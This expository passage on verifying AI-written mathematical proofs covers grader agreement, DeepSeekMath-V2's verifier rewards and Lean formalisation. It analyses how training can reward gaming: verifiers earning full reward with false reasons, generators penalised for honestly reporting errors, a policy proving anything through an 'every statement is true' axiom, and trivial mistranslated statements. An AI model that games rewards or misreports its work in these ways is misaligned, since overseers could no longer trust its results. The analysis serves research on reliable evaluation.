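Training a model to write solutions that are easy to check can lower its accuracy. Kim and Lee tried to avoid this by splitting the work between two models. The solver is trained only to get correct answers, and the translator rewrites its solutions in a form a verifier can check. The translator also has a "sneaky" role, in which it argues for wrong answers.

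On a set of grade-school problems, the solver was correct 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%. An ordinary prover-verifier game with the same base model reached 22.3%. Kim and Lee acknowledge that a difference in setup may explain part of the gap, because the solver could reason before the translator wrote its version, while the ordinary prover had no separate space for reasoning. They saw shorter and better-structured solutions in later rounds but did not test them on people.

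In this method, a translation counts as faithful if it gives the same final answer as the solver, even if its reasoning differs. This standard is enough for a rater who only needs to know whether the answer is right, but it could mislead a reader who wants to know how the model reached its answer, because the translation could replace a shortcut or a lucky guess with a sound argument.

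## How proofs without a checkable answer are graded

The prover-verifier experiments used grade-school problems, so an answer key could settle which solutions were right. A proof has no key to match. If a problem says "Prove that *n*² + *n* is even for every whole number *n*", the conclusion is already in the question, and good and bad proofs end with the same line. Here are three attempts:

- **Complete.** *n*² + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1). One of any two consecutive whole numbers is even, so the product is even.
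- **Abbreviated.** *n*² + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1), so it is even.
- **Half.** If *n* is even, then *n*² and *n* are both even, and so is their sum.

Every line of the half proof is true, but it omits the case where *n* is odd. A program that checked only the last line would accept the proof, and so would a reader who looked only for false statements, so a grader also has to check whether anything is missing.

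A model can reach the right numerical answer without giving a valid proof. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had people check the reasoning behind models' correct answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had similar accuracy on final answers alone, but also requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

### What a human grader does

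Olympiad graders usually work from a reference solution and a marking scheme, and give each proof between 0 and 7 points. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduced IMO-Bench, a set of tests at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Its grading guidelines describe four grades: 7 for a complete and rigorous proof, 6 for one with minor errors, 1 for a mostly wrong attempt with some relevant results, and 0 for an attempt with nothing of use. Graders could also give the scores in between, but the gap between 1 and 6 shows how much a proof's grade depends on whether its central argument works.

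A correct proof may differ from the reference solution, so *QEDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs, told its 48 experts to give full credit to any complete proof. Experts graded only problems in the areas where they publish. Two experts graded each proof where possible, and a third settled disagreements. The work took more than 1,000 hours.

Gaps in a proof take more judgement to grade than false statements. Pandit and colleagues told their labellers that whenever a solution cites a theorem, they should check that the theorem's conditions hold and that the solution uses its conclusion correctly. If a solution dismisses a case as similar to an earlier one, the labeller has to work out whether it is. In one olympiad solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two expressions are equal at a single point and then treated them as equal everywhere. The labellers caught the error, but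 an open model checking the same step passed it.

### How far experts agree

Experts agree fairly well on whether a proof is right, but much less on how many points a flawed one deserves. Dekoninck and colleagues recruited 13 judges, all former IMO contestants or finalists in their countries' selection, to mark 5,062 model-written proofs as correct or incorrect. About a tenth of the proofs were graded by two judges. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, and two experts graded the 48 resulting proofs. *IMProofBench* (2025) compared graders on 18 of its research-level problems.

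| Source | Scale | Same grade | Within one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dekoninck and colleagues | Correct or incorrect | 90.4% | Not applicable |
| Ospanov and colleagues | 0 to 7 | 58% | 85% |
| *IMProofBench* | 0 to 3 | 56.2% | 89.6% |

Agreement within one point is much easier to reach on a four-point scale than on an eight-point one. Much of the exact agreement on *IMProofBench* could be due to chance, since Cohen's kappa was only 0.40. The benchmark's graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, which a program could check, but only 66.7% of the time on whether a proof contained incorrect logic.

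Dekoninck and colleagues infer from the 90.4% that a single judge is wrong about 5% of the time. If each judge errs independently with probability *p*, two judges agree with probability

$$(1 - p)^2 + p^2$$

which is about 90.4% when *p* is 0.05. But the researchers also found that most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error. Some errors are presumably easy for anyone to overlook, and when both judges miss the same one, they agree on a wrong verdict. The true error rate is therefore probably above 5%.

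Projects that need one grade per proof usually have the graders discuss their scores and agree on one. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), graders flagged and discussed any two scores more than one point apart, along with smaller differences over partial credit. This makes a dataset consistent, though another pair of experts might have agreed on a different grade.

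### How well models find the errors

Pandit and colleagues tested 29 models at grading steps in *Hard2Verify*, their set of expert-labelled olympiad solutions. The strongest models were better than the weakest at identifying wrong steps, but hardly differed from them on correct steps.

| Model | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.5% | 61.7% |
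| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5% | 22.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4% | 10.1% |

Experts had marked 58% of all the steps correct. Of the steps that Llama accepted, 60% were correct, so its acceptance of a step was almost no evidence that the step was right. Of the steps that GPT-5 accepted, 86% were correct. The Qwen PRM scored 78.3 at finding the first error on *ProcessBench*, but only 37.3 here.

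Pandit and colleagues also had three models check their own solutions. The share of steps that a model judged correctly was nearly always higher than the share it had written correctly, and the researchers take this as a hopeful sign that checking is easier than solving. But a model that accepts every step judges the same share correctly as it wrote correctly, so a higher share shows only that the model checks better than it would by accepting everything.

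Luong and colleagues tested automatic grading on IMO-GradingBench, which has 1,000 expert-graded solutions. Models had to sort each solution into one of four categories of roughly equal size. The best model, o3, was right 54.0% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. Yet when they used a grader based on Gemini 2.5 Pro to score 14 models on sets of 30 problems, its average scores had a correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 with the experts' averages.

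The second grader had a reference solution and a marking scheme, which the models on GradingBench did not. Averaging also helped, because overrated proofs can offset underrated ones. Averaged scores are good enough for ranking models, but reinforcement learning rewards each proof separately, so accuracy on single proofs matters far more. Luong and colleagues found that their grader sometimes missed high-level logical errors and was too harsh on correct but unusual solutions.

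A simple verdict of correct or incorrect is easier to get right. GPT-5 matched the Open Proof Corpus judges' verdicts 89.3% of the time, and 90.8% with a majority vote over five attempts, which is about how often the judges matched each other. Only 36% of the test proofs were correct, so a grader that rejected every proof would have matched the judges 64% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1, which matched them 61.4% of the time.

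Newer models are still worse than experts at awarding points. Ospanov and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises large differences most. Agreement between their two experts was 0.76. The models they compared stayed below 0.70 with a reference solution and marking scheme, and the best reached 0.53 without either. The sample of 48 solutions to six problems is too small to rank the models, but the drop without a reference matters because open problems have no reference solution.

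The same researchers improved the grades by having a model write a defence of each possible score from 0 to 7, then rate the defences repeatedly, rating the promising ones more often. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with experts to 0.63, from 0.46 under majority voting. The method works only with a reference solution.

### DeepSeekMath-V2: training a verifier

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) aims to train a verifier that needs no reference solution, then use it as the reward for writing proofs. The researchers collected 17,503 problems from competition archives and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematical experts scored a sample of these proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one that is sound overall but has minor errors or omits details, and 0 to one with fatal errors or severe omissions. Under these rules, the complete proof about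 *n*² + *n* would get 1, the abbreviated one 0.5 and the half proof 0.

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, writes a report on any faults and gives a score *s*′. If the experts' score is *s*, the verifier's reward is

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

provided that the report follows the required format. A verifier that gives the half proof 0.5 earns 0.5, and one that gives it 0 earns 1.

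This formula does not depend on the faults in the report. A verifier could give the half proof 0, falsely claim as its reason that *n*² is not always even when *n* is even, never mention odd numbers, and still earn the full reward.

Shao and colleagues also had experts rate the reports 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the faults they described were real and justified the score. They trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these ratings, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the predicted rating. The average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores remained as accurate as before.

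The meta-verifier produced both of those quality figures, and the verifier had been trained to get high scores from it. Some of the rise may therefore reflect reports that the meta-verifier scores higher but that are no more accurate. Expert ratings of reports from before and after that training would show how much, but Shao and colleagues do not give any.

### Rewarding an honest self-assessment

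Models rarely indicate when a proof has failed. Among more than 1,700 incorrect proofs in the Open Proof Corpus, Dekoninck and colleagues found only 114 with a statement that the model could not solve the problem, and o3 produced all but five of those. Three of the four models they compared were also worse at judging their own proofs than the other models' proofs.

DeepSeek's proof generator therefore has to write a proof and then a report on it, in the same format as the verifier's. Its reward combines the two:

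$$R = 0.76\, R_Y + 0.24\, R_Z, \qquad R_Z = (1 - |s' - s|) \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

*R*<sub>Y</sub> is the verifier's score *s* for the proof, *s*′ is the score the generator gives its own proof, and *R*<sub>meta</sub> is the rating of the self-assessment. An output in the wrong format receives no reward. The table applies the formula to the three proofs, assuming an honest report is rated 1 and one that does not mention the gap is rated 0.

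| Proof | Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.76 + 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Abbreviated, honest report | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 + 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Abbreviated, overconfident report | 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 + 0 | 0.38 |
| Half, honest report | 0 | 0 | 0 + 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Half, overconfident report | 0 | 1 | 0 + 0 | 0.00 |

For the same flawed proof, an honest report adds 0.24 to the score. That isn't enough to make up for a bad proof, since the abbreviated proof with an overconfident report scores higher than the half proof with an honest one. The best strategy is to find the gap, fill it and then truthfully report that nothing is wrong.

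But the reward measures honesty by comparing the generator's score for its own proof with the verifier's score, so training penalises the generator for reporting an error that the verifier misses. If the verifier misses the gap in the half proof and gives it 1, a generator that also gives it 1 can earn the full 1.00, while one that correctly gives it 0 earns 0.76.

### Repeated checks in place of experts

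As the generator improves, its mistakes become harder to find, and the verifier needs new labelled examples to keep up. Shao and colleagues first speeded up their experts' work by giving them several verifier reports for each proof. They then automated the labelling:

1. The verifier writes *n* independent reports on a proof.
2. For each report that claims a fault, the meta-verifier makes *m* assessments. The claim stands if most of them confirm it.
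3. If at least *k* confirmed reports give the lowest score that any report gave, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no claimed fault survives, the proof gets a 1. Any other proof goes to an expert or is thrown out.

This procedure supplied all the labels in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say that checks showed good agreement with experts, but they give no figures.

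Repeated checking works because finding a fault is largely a matter of luck, while confirming one is easier. If each report has a 20% chance of identifying a certain gap, 16 independent reports will all miss it only 3% of the time. A simple majority vote would lose this advantage, because a fault mentioned in only three of the 16 reports would be outvoted. That may be why Pandit and colleagues saw no benefit from majority votes over up to 16 quick checks by GPT-OSS-20B, while letting the model reason for longer improved its judgements considerably. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that requiring a unanimous pass makes passes more reliable, while a majority vote recognises more of the correct proofs.

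The 3% figure depends on the reports being independent. But they all come from one model, so if the model always misses a certain gap, more reports won't catch it. The proof then gets a 1 and enters the training data, which trains the next verifier to accept the same gap. Only experts, or a verifier trained in some other way, could find such cases.

### What the experts confirmed

For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues started with 64 proofs and 64 reports on each. The generator revised the best proofs using the reports, for up to 16 rounds or until one proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematical experts then graded the highest-scoring proof for each problem.

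| Competition | Problems fully solved | Points |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12 | 98.3% (118 of 120) |

The best human score on that Putnam, an undergraduate competition, was 90. The proofs that experts judged complete had passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems the generator had usually found the real faults in its own attempt. This is good evidence that the verifier works on competition problems, although the experts were the company's own.

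Other results in the paper rest on the verifier's scores alone. These include a comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems, in which DeepSeekMath-V2 scored highest in every category, and a test of how much repeated revision helps. The comparison favours DeepSeekMath-V2 because it was trained to score well with that verifier and the other two models were not. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) suggests treating any gap between an automatic grader and human experts as a possible sign of reward hacking, and experts regraded full runs of its own system to look for such a gap. Expert grades on a sample of the 91 problems would have allowed the same check.

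### Proofs that a program can check

A computer can check every step of a proof if someone writes it in a formal language. In Lean, one of the most widely used, the complete proof about *n*² + *n* looks like this:

```lean
theorem sum_even (n : ℕ) : Even (n ^ 2 + n) := by
  have h : n ^ 2 + n = n * (n + 1) := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact Nat.even_mul_succ_self n
```

The first line is the statement that *n*² + *n* is even for any natural number *n*. The second proves the factorisation by routine algebra, the third substitutes it, and the last cites a library theorem that *n*(*n* + 1) is always even. A small program called the kernel checks each inference and accepts or rejects the whole proof. It would reject the half proof because the case of odd *n* would remain unproved.

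A proof assistant's acceptance of a proof can serve as a reward of 1. Yang and colleagues group it with the results of running a program, since both come from outside the model and need no judge for each attempt. The proof assistant's kernel certifies the entire argument, unlike the formal tools that researchers have used to label single steps. It gives no partial credit, like a reward for code that must pass every test.

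The greater obstacle used to be that models wrote formal proofs badly. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which learned by reinforcement learning in Lean, reached silver-medal level at the 2024 IMO using a great deal of computation. In 2025 Dekoninck and colleagues compared formal proofs with proofs in ordinary language on Putnam problems. The best openly available formal model solved under 19% of them, and Seed-Prover, a private multi-stage system, had reached 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote valid proofs in ordinary language for almost 83% of a subset.

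In 2026 AI agents worked on some of the longest proofs in mathematics. 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, describes FormaTheoria, a system by researchers at Tsinghua University and the University of Warwick that works directly from published papers. Between January and August it formalised four major theorems in about 994,000 lines of code. All four are steps towards the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups, the structures mathematicians use to describe symmetry. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports a computer-checked proof of the entire classification. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 people. Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of Lean.

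The agents in both projects mostly translated arguments that people had already found rather than solving new problems, but the translation also exposed errors in the originals. According to a Chinese news account, 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), Axiom's system found 34 substantial errors in the literature. One was in a 1986 argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key part of the classification proof. A claim in that argument had a counterexample, and Axiom's team worked out a repair with two specialists, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon. The classification still holds, but the false step had been in print for 40 years in a field whose experts depended on it. Given this, a 5% error rate for judges of competition proofs seems unsurprising.

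Some researchers want part of this rigour without using a formal language. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) has a model rewrite an ordinary proof as separate modules and check each one. On *Hard2Verify*, this method found all the known errors in a proof about as often as checking the whole proof did, and on a set of research papers it found them all more often. The checker is still a language model, so its approval doesn't guarantee that a proof is correct.

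### Whether the formal statement means what was intended

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but people still have to decide whether that statement is the theorem they wanted. If someone adds the condition `(h : Even n)` to the first line of the example, Lean will accept a proof that covers only even numbers, because it is a complete proof of the new, weaker theorem.

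Definitions need the same care. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, states that every finite simple group belongs to one of three infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. If the file defined "sporadic" as "any simple group outside the three families", the theorem would be trivially true and its proof a few lines long. Van Doorn's *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (2019) presented only the statement in Lean, and even that required definitions of the families and the sporadic groups. A mathematician has to read the statement and these definitions, which are tiny compared with 43.1 million lines but take expertise to check.

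Van Doorn's file also contains a line that would ruin an automatic reward:

```lean
axiom omitted {P : Prop} : P
```

One person openly added an axiom declaring that every statement is true, so that he could state theorems without proving them. A policy that could add such an axiom to its own work could prove anything, so the check must fix the statement in advance and list the axioms that a proof uses.

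How much people need to read depends on what the proof is for. Because the kernel has checked the whole chain, a wrong definition inside a lemma cannot make the final theorem false if the final statement does not use that definition. But the error matters when others reuse the lemma. In November 2026, Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* released a Lean version of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry, intended as a library from which people and AI agents can import single results. Each result therefore has to mean what the original says, and a permanent tag links it to its source so that readers can compare the two.

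Faithfulness to the original text is hard to automate because the sources are inconsistent. According to 韩, FormaTheoria's developers list faithfulness among their main difficulties. The system had to reconcile conflicting definitions in two classic works, and it stops at doubtful cases and hands them to a person.

A developer who trains on thousands of formal problems translated by a model faces the same risk of mistranslation on a larger scale. If a translated statement is accidentally trivial, the policy can earn reward without solving the intended problem, as with a weak unit test. If the statement is accidentally false, no honest attempt can earn the reward, as with an unfair unit test.

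### Proofs about programs

The same method can show that a program is correct for every input. For the leap-year function, the statement to prove would be that it follows the full leap-year rule. Nobody could prove this of `year % 4 == 0`, whether or not anyone had tested it on 1900. A proof for the corrected function would cover all years.

Large programs can have such proofs. In 2009 the developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, completed a proof in Isabelle that its C code does what its specification requires, assuming that the compiler and hardware work correctly. Projects like this are rare because someone has to write the specification. The specification for the leap-year function is as long as the program. The tests for the Django patch that changed `escape()` but not `urlize()` omitted a requirement, and a specification written by the same people might have omitted it too.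 Other things that users and maintainers care about, such as readable code or a clear page layout, are difficult to express as a theorem.
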